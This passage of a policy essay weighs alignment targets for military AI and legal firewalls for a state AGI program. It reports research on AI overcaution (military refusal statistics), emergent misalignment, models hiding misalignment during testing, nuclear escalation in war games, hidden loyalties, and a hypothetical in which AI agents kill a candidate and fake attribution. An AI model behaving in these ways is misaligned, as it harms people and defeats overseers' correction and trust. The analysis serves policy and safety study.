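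*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan et al., 2025) describes a related but more dangerous system, the "AI henchman". A henchman breaks the law when that helps its principal (the person it works for), even without being told to. It may obey most laws most of the time, like a drug smuggler who never speeds, but only to keep its principal out of trouble.

O'Keefe and colleagues propose obedience within the law. A law-following AI is loyal to its principal but refuses illegal orders, whoever gives them, and does not use illegal means to carry out lawful ones. They want the law to require this of AI agents in high-stakes settings such as government. They doubt that an agent should have to obey every law, and care much more that it obeys the Constitution and laws against murder than laws against jaywalking.

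The leading AI companies combine human control with a published set of values. Their earlier documents relied on the law. In its 2023 constitution, Anthropic told its Claude models to prefer the responses least associated with illegal activity, and OpenAI's February 2025 Model Spec required models to comply with applicable laws. The newer documents rely more on judgment. On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI made faithfulness the foundation, within firm boundaries that it sets. Microsoft's draft code of conduct ranks human control above finishing a task and requires models to accept shutdown, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026).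 Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training.

Under Anthropic's constitution of January 2026, Claude should not undermine human oversight, but it should also refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately, even if the request comes from Anthropic. The constitution covers only the company's general-access models, so a specialized military version could follow different rules.

Finally, developers could give a system values and little deference to people. Such a system would treat an order as one consideration among many, and might act without permission, for example by warning the people an order would harm. Few people propose this for weapons. A program could still end up with it by accident if its developers taught the system values but failed to teach it deference.

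Refusing an order is different from resisting control. A drone that declines to fire can still let an officer switch it off, retrain it or give the job to a pilot. Law-following AI and the companies' approach are both compatible with this kind of refusal, which resembles a conscientious objector's. A system with little deference might also stop the pilot from firing.

### Two orders

Suppose a brigade commander orders an AI-controlled drone to destroy a building on the target list as an ammunition store. The commander has the authority to give the order, and a military lawyer has approved the target. But the drone's cameras show ambulances arriving every few minutes and people carrying stretchers through the door. The law of war protects hospitals, although they can lose that protection if the enemy fights from them.

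A year later, the president orders a similar system that runs cyber operations to shut off the phones and freeze the bank accounts of 2,000 opposition party organizers, two weeks before an election. Government lawyers have signed a memo calling the organizers foreign agents and the order lawful.

| Alignment target | The suspected hospital | The opposition party |
|---|---|---|
| **Obedience to command** | Reports the ambulances, then fires if the commander repeats the order | Complies, because the president has authority |
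| **Obedience within the law** | Declines unless someone shows that the building is a lawful target | Depends on whose reading of the law it follows |
| **Human control with published values** | Declines, explains why, and lets people take over | Refuses if its values rule out helping anyone seize power |
| **Values with little deference** | Declines, and may warn the hospital | Refuses, and may lock officials out of the network |

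In the hospital case, every system except the last might start by sending the commander the same message and differ only after he replies. He may know that the enemy moved its ammunition into the hospital last night and is using ambulances as cover, in which case the obedient system's willingness to fire is an advantage. An enemy who learned that the drones always refuse such strikes could paint red crosses on its ammunition stores.

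In the second case, the government's memo could persuade a law-following system that defers to government lawyers. The system with little deference is the hardest for a would-be dictator to use, but it could also lock out an honest president whose intentions it misjudged.

### The case for obedience

The strongest argument for obedience is accountability. If an obedient drone warns its commander, he repeats the order, and it hits a hospital, investigators can find the warning in the log and ask why he ignored it. If a drone wrongly refuses to fire and 40 soldiers die, responsibility is harder to assign, because the cause may be a training decision that an engineer made two years earlier.

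Obedience would also make AI systems more predictable. Human refusals are usually scattered, so when one pilot declines a mission, another can fly it. Copies of one AI model are likely to respond to the same evidence in the same way, so a mistaken belief about ambulances could ground 500 drones in an afternoon. An army relying on those drones would discover the problem during a battle.

Obedience would also ensure that officers can stop a system, since "stop" is an order. This is a good argument against giving a system little deference, but a weak one against the other two alternatives, because developers can teach a system to decline certain orders and still accept shutdown, as Microsoft's draft requires.

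The law has a better claim to constrain a national army than the values AI companies publish for their models, because nobody elected those companies. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, list four advantages of laws over moral principles: legislatures enact them democratically, there is an authoritative list of them, they are usually more precise, and courts can settle disputes about them. These are reasons to prefer law-following AI to AI that follows a company's values, but they do not show that a machine should judge legality at all, because the law already binds the commander, who has lawyers to consult.

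### What refusal protects against

American soldiers may presume that an order is lawful, but they must refuse one that is clearly illegal. O'Keefe and colleagues illustrate the value of this duty with a story set in 2032. A president who is losing an election secretly orders a team of military AI agents to kill her opponent, an order that human soldiers would have had a duty to refuse. The agents hack his self-driving campaign bus, steer it off a bridge and imitate a foreign group's coding style to hide their role.

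A leader who wants to become a dictator through a coup needs soldiers, police officers and officials to cooperate, and some of them may refuse, warn others or work slowly. In August 1991, Soviet special forces declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within days.

The more people a plot needs, the more likely it is that one of them will expose or block it. Suppose a plot needs 1,000 people, and each has a 1% chance of doing so. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody does is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. If obedient AI systems do most of the work and the plot needs only 50 people, that chance rises to 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%. This calculation overstates the protection that people provide, because real people watch one another rather than deciding independently, and plenty of coups have succeeded with human soldiers. Replacing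 most of the people would still remove much of that protection.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) identifies three dangers: AI workforces loyal to a single leader, hidden loyalties built into a system, and exclusive access to the most powerful AI. Obedience to command would create the loyal workforce openly, since whoever is at the top of the chain commands every copy. A secret, defense-led program could add the other two, because it would limit access to its best models and few outsiders could inspect them for a hidden loyalty, such as one to the program's director.

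Obedience may also provide less accountability than it appears to. People obey the law partly because they fear prison or a lawsuit, and a machine has no such fear. O'Keefe and colleagues give the example of a state prison warden who withholds a prisoner's medicine out of spite. The prisoner can sue the warden under a federal civil rights statute. If an AI system running the prison did the same, the prisoner could not sue it under that statute, because only a "person" can be liable, and the state itself may be immune.

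Presidents may be protected from prosecution too. In 2024 the Supreme Court held that a president cannot be prosecuted for acts within the exclusive core of presidential power. Lawyers dispute whether that covers an unlawful military order, but O'Keefe and colleagues point out that a president might be confident enough of immunity to give one. If the president is immune and the machine cannot be punished, only the human officers between them can be held responsible, and automation would reduce their number.

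Whoever controls a model's training can remove the refusals built into it. The refusals therefore protect against people who can give the model orders but cannot retrain it, such as a rogue general or, if the safeguards are good, a president. They offer little protection against the program's own leaders unless someone else has to approve changes to the model.

### Who decides what is lawful

A law-following system needs a way to decide what the law requires. It could rely on its own reading of statutes and cases, but O'Keefe and colleagues worry that it might reach radically unorthodox conclusions and that acting on them would be dangerous. It could instead predict how a court would rule. This ties the decision to a human institution, but many rules that bind the executive branch are unlikely ever to reach a court. Developers would also have to prevent the system from treating an act as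 legal because it expects a bribed judge or a presidential pardon.

Deferring to the government's lawyers would suit the armed forces best, but it would probably fail when it mattered most. The president can issue interpretations of the law that bind the whole executive branch. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether Congress could require systems that sometimes reject those interpretations. If it could not, the law-following system would accept the memo in the second example and shut off the phones.

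Courts could also gain too much power. If every military system followed the latest ruling, a single district judge could change how all of them behaved. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest sending such disputes to panels of district judges chosen at random from around the country, modeled on the three-judge panels that hear some election cases.

Even a perfect reading of the law would leave gaps. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) notes that some acts are harmless when people do them but harmful at the speed and scale of AI, and that legal concepts such as intent do not transfer easily to machines. A law-following system might therefore help build profiles of Americans from purchased records, which a system with published values might decline to do.

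*The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) raises a different problem. Without checks for strategic misalignment, in which a system behaves well only because its developers are testing it, the law-following approach could reward systems for convincingly imitating lawfulness.

Soldiers face some of the same uncertainty, so military law requires them to refuse only orders that are obviously illegal. An AI system held to the same standard would avoid most of the disputes above. It might not refuse to strike a suspected hospital when the evidence is mixed, but it would refuse an order to shoot prisoners.

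The standard could also be stricter at home than in battle, because a mistaken delay does less harm there. Soldiers may die within the hour if a system wrongly delays a strike on an ammunition store, but if it wrongly refuses to freeze a political party's bank accounts, the government can go to a judge, and little is lost by waiting a few days. A short list of domestic acts that a military system will not perform without a court order would therefore hinder the armed forces very little.

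### How often refusals would be wrong

Suppose commanders order 1,000 strikes, 10 of which are, unknown to them, against protected sites. A system that objects to 9 of those 10, and mistakenly to 2% of the 990 lawful strikes (about 20), objects about 29 times. About 69% of those objections are wrong, even though the system rarely misjudges a lawful target.

If an objection means refusal, commanders lose 20 lawful strikes to prevent 9 unlawful ones. If it means pausing until an officer has checked, and each check takes 10 minutes, the 29 checks take just under five hours of officers' time across 1,000 strikes. Pausing is clearly better whenever there is time for it. A gun defending a ship may have only seconds, but it is shooting at missiles, so it is much less likely to hit a hospital by mistake.

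Public models currently refuse far more than this in some tests. In *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) tested 31 public models and 3 military ones on 221 questions, written by US Army veterans, that soldiers would realistically and commonly ask. The table shows some of the results for public models.

| Model | Answered | Refused | Deflected |
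|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.7% | 25.8% | 6.2% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 39.2% | 45.1% | 12.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38.0% | 60.3% | 1.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.2% | 95.2% | 0.6% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | 97.3% | 0.8% |

(Deflected means that the model gave a vague answer or changed the subject. The rest were blank responses or cases where the model lacked the information.)

The highest refusal rate was 98.2%, for an Amazon model. These numbers would be alarming for an army, but they overstate the everyday problem because the veterans deliberately chose questions that a model was likely to refuse. FitzGerald and colleagues also work for EdgeRunner AI, which builds military models, and they argue for eliminating refusals in such models. The government can also get different safeguards from the public's, as the nuclear weapons laboratories did with the commercial model they licensed.

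For *ARMOR 2025*, Johns, Jin and colleagues (2026) wrote 519 multiple-choice questions based on the Pentagon's law of war manual, rules of engagement and ethics regulation, and tested 21 models on them. No model refused more than 1.7% of the questions. Average accuracy ranged from about 81% to 95%, with lower scores on moral reasoning and the treatment of detainees.

The difference comes largely from the questions. Johns and colleagues removed violent content by hand and asked models to pick the correct rule from a short list, while the veterans asked for open-ended help on sensitive subjects. DeepSeek R1 was the public model most willing to answer the veterans, yet it refused questions in nine of the twelve categories of the multiple-choice test. A single refusal rate is therefore weak evidence of how a model would behave in a war.

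Johns and colleagues think even rare refusals matter because they cluster around subjects such as when troops may open fire. Some models appeared to react to words like "engage" and "hostile intent" rather than to the question itself. One question also shows the risk of replacing the law with a simple value such as never harming civilians. It describes a strike likely to kill 15 civilians, and the correct answer is that the strike may go ahead only if the harm is not excessive compared with the military advantage and the attackers take feasible precautions.

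Neither test gives models unlawful orders to see whether they refuse. A model that answered every question from the veterans would get a perfect score, whether its developers had trained it to follow the law or to obey anyone in uniform. To distinguish these two kinds of training, testers would need pairs of similarly worded lawful and unlawful orders, and would have to report both how often the model refused lawful orders and how often it obeyed unlawful ones.

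FitzGerald and colleagues offer some evidence on how durable refusals are. One of their military models, adapted from an OpenAI model, answered 3.0% of the questions, the same share as the original, so training it for military tasks had not removed its refusals. They then deliberately removed many of them, which slightly reduced the model's performance on other military tasks. Removing more refusals reduced performance much further. They recommend training military models without refusal examples from the start, while keeping safety behaviors that do not interfere with a mission.

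### Language models in simulated crises

A system with little deference would rely on its own judgment, and researchers have tested the judgment of language models by having them act as national leaders. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues found that several models tended to escalate in simple conflict scenarios. The same year, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in an imagined crisis between the US and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and changes in the scenario strongly affected the models' behavior.

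*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes a longer and more realistic test with newer models. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The simulation occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one to represent accidents.

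Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 12 of its 14 games (86%), Gemini in 11 (79%) and GPT-5.2 in 9 (64%), counting a game twice when a model played itself. Gemini chose all-out nuclear war once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because simulated accidents escalated a choice that was already extreme. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

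GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical nuclear threshold in 1 of 6 games without a deadline and in all 8 games with one. Its win rate was 0% without deadlines and 75% with them. A military that tested it only in open-ended games would have concluded that it was cautious, perhaps too cautious. Payne could not fully separate the effect of the deadlines from the rest of each scenario, but the change was large enough that any serious test should include time pressure.

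In one game, GPT-5.2 chose a nuclear campaign on the final turn and described the strikes as "strictly limited to military targets". This also matters for law-following AI, because a model can use the language of the law of war to justify a choice that most people would consider catastrophic. Evaluators therefore have to judge its actions as well as its justifications.

Payne's results are weaker evidence about military training because nobody trained these models for war or gave them orders to obey or refuse. The game assigned them roles, including one leader with a high tolerance for risk, and they won by gaining the upper hand over the other side. No humans played the same games for comparison, though Payne considers the rates of nuclear use remarkably high by historical standards.

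All of Payne's games were also in English. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) tested whether the language of a prompt can strengthen a model's restraint. An alliance whose officers use several languages might need to test a model in each of them.

The experiments are a good reason not to let a current model decide on its own whether to escalate. They support human control, which all the targets except little deference provide in some form. They do not support choosing obedience over law-following AI, because people decide whether to go to war under both.

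### When narrow training spreads

A program could choose a sensible alignment target and damage it later by training the model for a particular job. In 2025, Betley and colleagues gave already trained models further training, called fine-tuning, on code with hidden security flaws. The models became misaligned in general, including in their answers to open-ended questions about power and harm unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

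*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) summarizes the follow-up work, in which other researchers produced the effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations for extreme sports, and found it in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models.

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on risky financial data raised the share of its test answers that counted as misaligned from 0% to 40.7% and lowered its score on an honesty test from 56.3% to 46.2%. The researchers then adjusted the model's internal activity to push it toward honesty, which reduced the misaligned share to between 20.8% and 24.2%, depending on the method.

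However, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that misalignment varies between questions, and that a model's internal activity before the narrow training helps predict which answers will be misaligned afterwards. A military could use this to decide where to look for problems, but could not assume from a few aligned answers that the whole model was aligned.

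How far this applies to military training depends on what the training teaches. In the harmful examples from these experiments, users asked for working code or sound advice and got something dangerous. Most military training, such as teaching a model to recognize tanks or plan fuel deliveries, gives officers what they asked for. Betley and colleagues also found that insecure code did not have the same effect when the user requested it for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security class. Lawful military requests would probably be closer to that case.

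The danger is greater if a program rewards a model for carrying out plainly wrong orders. Suppose engineers who want a model that never hesitates train it on 5,000 examples, 200 of which show it agreeing to target civilians because a superior insisted. The engineers might intend to teach only obedience, but the model could learn a broader disregard for harm, which might affect its advice on medical supplies or its reports to the same superiors. If it also became less honest, as the Llama model did, the officers would lose the predictability that made obedience attractive.

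FitzGerald and colleagues recommend leaving refusal examples out of the training data. This is a milder step than rewarding harmful behavior, and the experiments on emergent misalignment do not test it. A program could test it by training one copy of its model with the refusal examples and another without, then asking both the same open-ended questions about power, honesty and harm. It could repeat the test after every round of military training and compare the answers with those of the model it started from.

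## Laws and structures meant to keep research civilian

Developers can train an AI model to refuse some orders, but whoever controls the training can remove the refusals. Legislators have tried to make research harder to redirect to weapons by writing limits into charters, budgets and rules about materials. Some of these limits have lasted about 70 years, and one lasted about a year.

In the table, "held" means a rule still works as intended. "Reinterpreted" means officials kept the words but came to allow more under them. "Repealed" means legislators removed or loosened the rule.

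| Barrier | Original limit | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **CERN Convention, 1953** | No military work | Held |
| **US Space Act, 1958** | NASA runs civilian space work, the Defense Department runs military space work | Held |
| **Japan's space rules, 1969** | Peaceful purposes only | Reinterpreted from 1985, repealed in 2008–2012 |
| **Mansfield Amendment, 1969** | The Pentagon funds only research with a direct military use | Repealed after a year |
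| **European Space Agency Convention, 1975** | "Exclusively peaceful purposes" | Reinterpreted |
| **US spent fuel ban, 1982** | No plutonium from commercial reactors in weapons | Held, but does not cover tritium |
| **EU research program, 2021 rules** | Civilian uses only | Partly repealed in 2025 |
| **British and American AI safety institutes, 2023** | None in law | Reinterpreted in 2025 |

### Charters

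The *National Aeronautics and Space Act of 1958 (Unamended)* (1958), which created NASA, puts a civilian agency in charge of the country's space activities, except those "peculiar to or primarily associated with" weapons, military operations or defense. The Defense Department runs those. If the two disagree about who should run a project, the President decides.

Smaller provisions supported this division. NASA's administrator and deputy had to come from civilian life. NASA had as many representatives on a liaison committee as the Defense Department and the armed services combined, and either side could appeal to the President, whereas the 1946 atomic energy law had given only the military side a formal appeal. For four years the President could also transfer space work from other agencies into NASA, and Eisenhower used this power to move JPL and von Braun's Army rocket team.

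The liaison committee disappeared in 1965, but the division between civilian and military space work was still in the U.S. Code's *Congressional declaration of policy and purpose*, almost word for word, in March 2026. It probably lasted because the armed forces had little reason to oppose it. The Space Act kept NASA civilian without limiting military uses of space, and the armed forces had their own space program, including spy satellites run by an office whose existence the government kept secret until 1992. By the early 1980s they were spending more on space than NASA.

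CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, has a stricter rule. Under its *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), CERN "shall have no concern with work for military requirements" and must publish its results or make them generally available. Its staff may not take instructions from any government. Amending the convention requires written acceptance from every member state. If each of CERN's 25 members independently had a 90% chance of accepting military work, the chance that all of them would accept would be 0.9²⁵, or about 7%.

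CERN enforces the rule mainly by choosing its partners. John Ellis, a physicist at King's College London, gives examples in *Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses* (2025), a collection of essays by scientists. On one visit with CERN's director-general, talks with a possible partner ended early after the hosts said they worked on military lasers. CERN dropped another institute after learning that it worked on ballistic missiles. Some partner institutes do both civilian and military research on campuses divided by a fence, and CERN works only with the civilian side. But about 12,000 outside researchers use the laboratory, and Ellis admits that it is difficult to check what each of them does elsewhere. CERN also bars military and defense uses of the technologies it offers to industry.

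CERN's members give up little by following its rule to keep research civilian, because particle physics has few direct military uses and they can build weapons elsewhere. They would lose more by dropping the rule. Ellis credits it with a key role in making CERN a global center that has hosted teams from India and Pakistan, and from Iran and the United States.

The 1975 convention of the European Space Agency (ESA) is equally hard to amend, since every member must accept a change, but its limit on military work has proved much more flexible. It commits ESA to "exclusively peaceful purposes", which members came to read as "non-aggressive". On that reading, ESA may build a satellite that helps an army see or communicate, but not a weapon. In November 2025 ministers were able to commit more than €1 billion to European Resilience from Space, a program that will serve armed forces as well as civilians,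 without amending the convention.

ESA's rule leaves more room for argument than CERN's because it describes an intention instead of identifying a customer the organization may not serve. ESA also builds things that armies want, so better wording might only have led its members to amend the convention or set up the program elsewhere.

Japan reinterpreted its limit on military uses of space and later repealed it. In 1969 the Diet, Japan's parliament, resolved that the country would develop space for peaceful purposes only, and officials took this to exclude all military use. In 1985 the government decided that the armed forces could use types of satellite already in general civilian use. After a North Korean missile flew over Japan in 1998, the government ordered reconnaissance satellites, which it placed under the Cabinet and described as also useful in disasters. The Basic Space Law of 2008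 made national security an aim of space policy. In 2012 the Diet removed the peaceful-purposes limit from the law governing JAXA, the national space agency.

### Funding rules

Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment in 1969 to try to keep the Pentagon out of civilian science. Senator Mike Mansfield thought civilian agencies should pay for basic research. His amendment barred the Pentagon from funding any project without "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation". Pentagon officials applied this test to their own projects. A year later, Congress required only that the Defense Secretary see a potential relationship, a standard almost any project could meet.

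The amendment moved some research out of the Pentagon. In 1972, for example, the National Science Foundation took over a group of university materials laboratories that ARPA had funded. But scientists who kept Pentagon funding had a reason to emphasize the military uses of their work, or to choose projects that had them. A rule that makes a defense agency justify all its research by military value can push the research it keeps closer to weapons.

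The European Union kept defense out of its civilian research fund, Horizon Europe, which has about €95 billion for 2021–2027, and had a separate fund for defense research. In December 2025 the EU made a "targeted exception" to the civilian-only rule. *Regulation (EU) 2025/2653* (2025) justifies the exception by citing Russia's war against Ukraine and small defense companies' difficulty finding finance.

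The exception took effect on June 17, 2026, according to Science|Business' *Starting this month, the EU innovation agency can support dual-use and defence*. Start-ups working on dual-use technologies such as AI and robotics can now apply for grants of up to €2.5 million and investments of up to €30 million. A separate €100 million call is for companies working on technologies such as missile defense and drones. EUbusiness' *EU launches EUR 100m defence scale up call* (2026) reports that no EU program had previously bought shares directly in defense companies.

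The €100 million is only about 0.1% of Horizon Europe's budget, and the exception applies only to the current program. But the research commissioner had already confirmed in July 2025 that the next program, for 2028–2034, would support dual-use projects throughout, according to Science|Business' *Parliament divided over dual use*. The Council of the European Union's *Horizon Europe Package* (2026) records that member governments endorsed a "dual-use by design" approach in June 2026, with a cap on how much the EU's innovation agency could spend on defense-focused technology. The rules are not final. The Brussels Times' *EU lawmakers support €200b Horizon plan to strengthen research and innovation* (2026) reports that a European Parliament committee adopted its position in November, but the full Parliament still had to approve it and negotiate with governments.

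The EU's changes also let it exclude foreign-controlled companies from some dual-use projects, though its rules for purely civilian projects stay the same. The regulation gives AI gigafactories, a planned network of very large data centers, a role in the "rapid expansion of the power of AI in defence technologies". Civilian researchers and defense companies could end up competing for the same chips.

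Engineers and scientists disagree about whether the old rule made sense. CESAER's *A dual-use research & innovation framework for Europe* (2026), from an association of technical universities, accepts a yes-or-no test for export controls but rejects one for research programs, because all advanced technologies in strategic fields have some defense relevance. It proposes grading projects by how relevant they are to defense. *Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses*, by the German disarmament researchers Thea Riebe and Jürgen Altmann, describes the opposite view, held by their professional association, which warns that funding dual-use work creates gray areas and makes it harder for researchers to choose purely civilian work.

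Some universities have set their own limits on military research. After the Second World War, the occupying powers banned it at the Technical University of Berlin, which had worked on the V-2, and the university reaffirmed the ban in 1991. More than 70 German universities and research institutes now have similar bans, known as "civil clauses". Their legal position varies, because a clause may conflict with the constitution's protection of academic freedom. In 2024 Bavaria passed a law that bans civil clauses and pushes universities to cooperate with the army.

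### Spent fuel and tritium

In the early 1980s the US Energy Department considered extracting plutonium for warheads from the used fuel of commercial power stations. Congress responded in 1982 by banning the use of "special nuclear material" from licensed commercial reactors for nuclear explosives. The ban became law in January 1983 and has held. It was soon easy to obey, because the government had made so much plutonium in its own reactors that in the 1990s it declared about 50 tonnes surplus.

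Tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen that increases the power of warheads, was in shorter supply. About 5.5% of it decays each year, so the armed forces need a steady supply, and the government's last tritium-producing reactor shut down in 1988. Ten years later the Energy Department chose to make it in reactors owned by the Tennessee Valley Authority, an electric utility. Since 2003 one of them, Watts Bar, has made tritium for warheads while generating electricity for the public. This is legal because the legal term "special nuclear material" covers plutonium and enriched uranium but not tritium. Officials also pointed out that the federal government already owned the utility.

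An AI law could leave a similar gap. If Congress barred the armed forces from using a civilian model's weights, military engineers could still ask the model millions of questions and train a smaller model on its answers. This process, called distillation, doesn't require access to the weights. A useful ban would also have to cover the model's outputs and anything trained on them.

### Two AI institutes with new names

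Britain and the United States set up AI safety institutes in 2023 to test advanced models. Neither institute had a legislative charter. The British institute belongs to the government's science department, and the American one to the Commerce Department's standards agency, NIST.

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers said it would concentrate on risks such as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech. It would also work with the defense ministry's science laboratory. In June 2025 the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which was to test for demonstrable risks such as hacking and to evaluate foreign models.

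Neither institute builds weapons, and both still do much the same testing as before. The American institute had also been leading a national security task force that included the Pentagon and the NSA since November 2024. The new names are therefore weak evidence of drift, but better evidence of how easily a government can change the purpose of a body that has no statute, because neither legislature had to vote.

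The more important change may be in who decides which models to test. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) reports that an executive order of June 2026 lets the NSA, an intelligence agency, determine when a model is advanced enough to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers can then voluntarily submit the model for a pre-release review managed by a civilian department.

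### A firewall for a state AGI program

The barriers that held deprived the armed forces of little, because the Defense Department had its own rockets, CERN's members had their own weapons laboratories, and the United States had plenty of plutonium. Japan changed its rules after a missile flight, and the EU after an invasion, because these events made restraint look riskier. Keeping an AGI program civilian would be harder from the start, because the armed forces would want the general model itself.

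Congress could start with separate appropriations, funding the general model and its civilian uses through a civilian agency and making the armed forces pay for their own adaptations from the defense budget. This would avoid repeating the Shuttle program, in which the Air Force set requirements without paying for them. It would also show outsiders the split between civilian and military spending, which Genesis does not report. But a president can sometimes move money after Congress has appropriated it. In 2019 Trump declared a national emergency and redirected $3.6 billion from military construction to a border wall. That took money from the armed forces, but a president could also try to move civilian money to them.

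Requiring a civilian head would address the problem seen at the Soviet rocket institute, whose first director came from a military laboratory and put artillery first. But such a rule may not be enough, since the Atomic Energy Commission's civilian leaders also put weapons first. Legislators can also waive it. A former officer must normally have been out of uniform for years before becoming Defense Secretary, but Congress made exceptions for James Mattis in 2017 and Lloyd Austin in 2021.

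A published statement of purpose would help if it ranked the program's goals. Congress told the Atomic Energy Commission that defense came first, for example, and the commissioners acted accordingly. ESA's experience suggests naming forbidden acts instead of using adjectives such as "peaceful". A law could bar the program's staff from training a model to select targets or guide weapons. Forbidden cyber operations would be harder to define, because attack and defense use the same skills.

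An outside inspector would address the problem seen with the Fermi reactor, when the Atomic Energy Commission withheld its own advisers' doubts about safety. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a special inspector general with technical staff, like the one Congress created to watch spending on Afghanistan's reconstruction. Her proposed oversight board would be led by civilians and could borrow its appointment rules from the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which has up to five Senate-confirmed experts, no more than three of them from one party. The safety board can only make recommendations to the Energy Department, but her board's decisions would be binding.

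Her board would not prevent drift toward weapons by itself, because she would limit it as far as possible to technical safety and leave strategic uses of the model to others, partly to avoid concentrating power. The board would therefore approve a weapons model that passed its safety tests. The inspector would need a separate duty to report how much of the program's money, computing time and staff went to military work.

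The executive branch can also block or remove the inspectors who oversee it. The Defense Secretary can stop an audit by the Pentagon's inspector general on national security grounds, but must then tell Congress. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general without giving Congress the notice the law requires. A federal judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate them. An inspector who reported to Congress, as its auditors at the GAO do, would be harder to remove.

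### Weights, chips and military copies

Access is the main thing that separates civilian from military uses of a general model, so control of the weights matters more than any statement of purpose. A civilian agency could hold the weights in encrypted form, require two officials from different agencies to approve each copy, and keep a register of copies open to the inspector. These controls would address the problem that a defense-led program could easily change a list of permissions. The register would not reveal copies made secretly, and it would be of little use once a military copy ran on a classified network.

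The agency could also record what its chips are used for. If it had 1 million chips, it would have 8.76 billion chip-hours a year. An armed force that ran a targeting service on 50,000 chips all year would use 5% of the total, and an inspector would have a good chance of noticing. Adapting the model for a weapon might take only 1 million chip-hours, or about 0.01%. Computing records can therefore show whether the military is using the program heavily, but they are a poor way to find a single weapons project. To find one, an inspector would have to read the descriptions of computing jobs and sample the training data.

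Rules for sharing with the military are probably the most useful part of a firewall, because some sharing will happen. The Space Act requires NASA to give defense agencies discoveries of military value, and requires those agencies to give NASA information useful to civilian work. Without the second requirement, the military can keep useful information from civilian researchers, as happened with the Navy's classified seafloor maps.

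An AGI program could give the armed forces a finished copy of each general model at a published price and on published terms. Military engineers would adapt it in their own buildings and could not demand changes to the shared model. In return, the military would have to report safety problems and general research results within 90 days, unless a named official certified in writing that a result had to stay secret. Officials could avoid reporting by signing a certificate for everything. Congress could limit that by requiring an annual count of certificates, as it does for disclosed software flaws.

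Sharing one general model between civilian and military programs is less strict than CERN's ban on military work, but it costs less than running two separate programs. If a general model costs $20 billion a year and adapting it for military use costs $5 billion, the total with a shared model is $25 billion. If the armed forces train their own general model, the total is $45 billion. The United States could afford separate rockets for NASA and the Air Force, but few countries could afford two AGI programs.

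### Changing the rules

If the program published an alignment target, outsiders would know what its models are trained to follow, including which orders they should refuse. This would address a problem exposed by Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, which is that a government department with its own model could change the usage rules by internal memo. The program would also need to publish a target and test results for the military copy, since a limit on the civilian model may not hold in versions adapted from it. To keep enemies from exploiting the refusals, the program could publish the principles and let cleared inspectors check the details.

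Requiring legislation for any change to these rules would prevent what happened to the AI institutes, whose purposes changed by announcement. Legislation also takes time, which gives opponents a chance to object. But the Mansfield Amendment lasted only a year, and Congress can bury a change in a defense bill of more than 1,000 pages. An American law also cannot require a future Congress to have more than a simple majority to change it. A 60-day wait between publishing a proposed change and voting on it would offer some protection, although a later Congress could vote to skip it.

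An emergency is the greatest danger to all of these rules. A president who believed a rival was weeks from a decisive attack would have strong reasons to take the model, and might be right. The Defense Production Act gives the president a lawful way to prioritize chips and contracts. A firewall with no emergency exception would probably fail its first test, and that failure would make the next breach easier.

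A better rule might let the President suspend the firewall for 30 days, after which it would return automatically unless Congress voted to extend the suspension. By contrast, the National Emergencies Act of 1976 lets the President extend an emergency by renewing it each year, and the one President Carter declared in November 1979, during the Iran hostage crisis, was still in force in 2025. The military should also have to return or delete what it took, though deletion is hard to verify and officers would remember what they had learned.

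Secrecy is a slower danger because it can grow without any announcement. The Space Act kept classified information out of NASA's reports to Congress, which did little harm because most secret space work was done elsewhere. In an AGI program, classified work could grow in the same buildings as civilian work, and the public reports would become less complete each year while remaining accurate. Legislators could ask how many staff have access to classified projects and what share of the program's chips and money those projects use. These totals would reveal little to an enemy, and a steady rise in them would be a sign of drift.

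Staff are another source of information. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a channel for technical staff to dispute decisions anonymously through a representative. Existing US law protects contractors who report a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. She would lower this standard for AI, because such a danger may be hard to prove in advance. Even the lower standard might not protect a researcher who reported that a civilian project had become a weapon, if the weapon were safe for its operators. A firewall law would therefore have to protect reports of broken rules too.

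### Projects shared between countries

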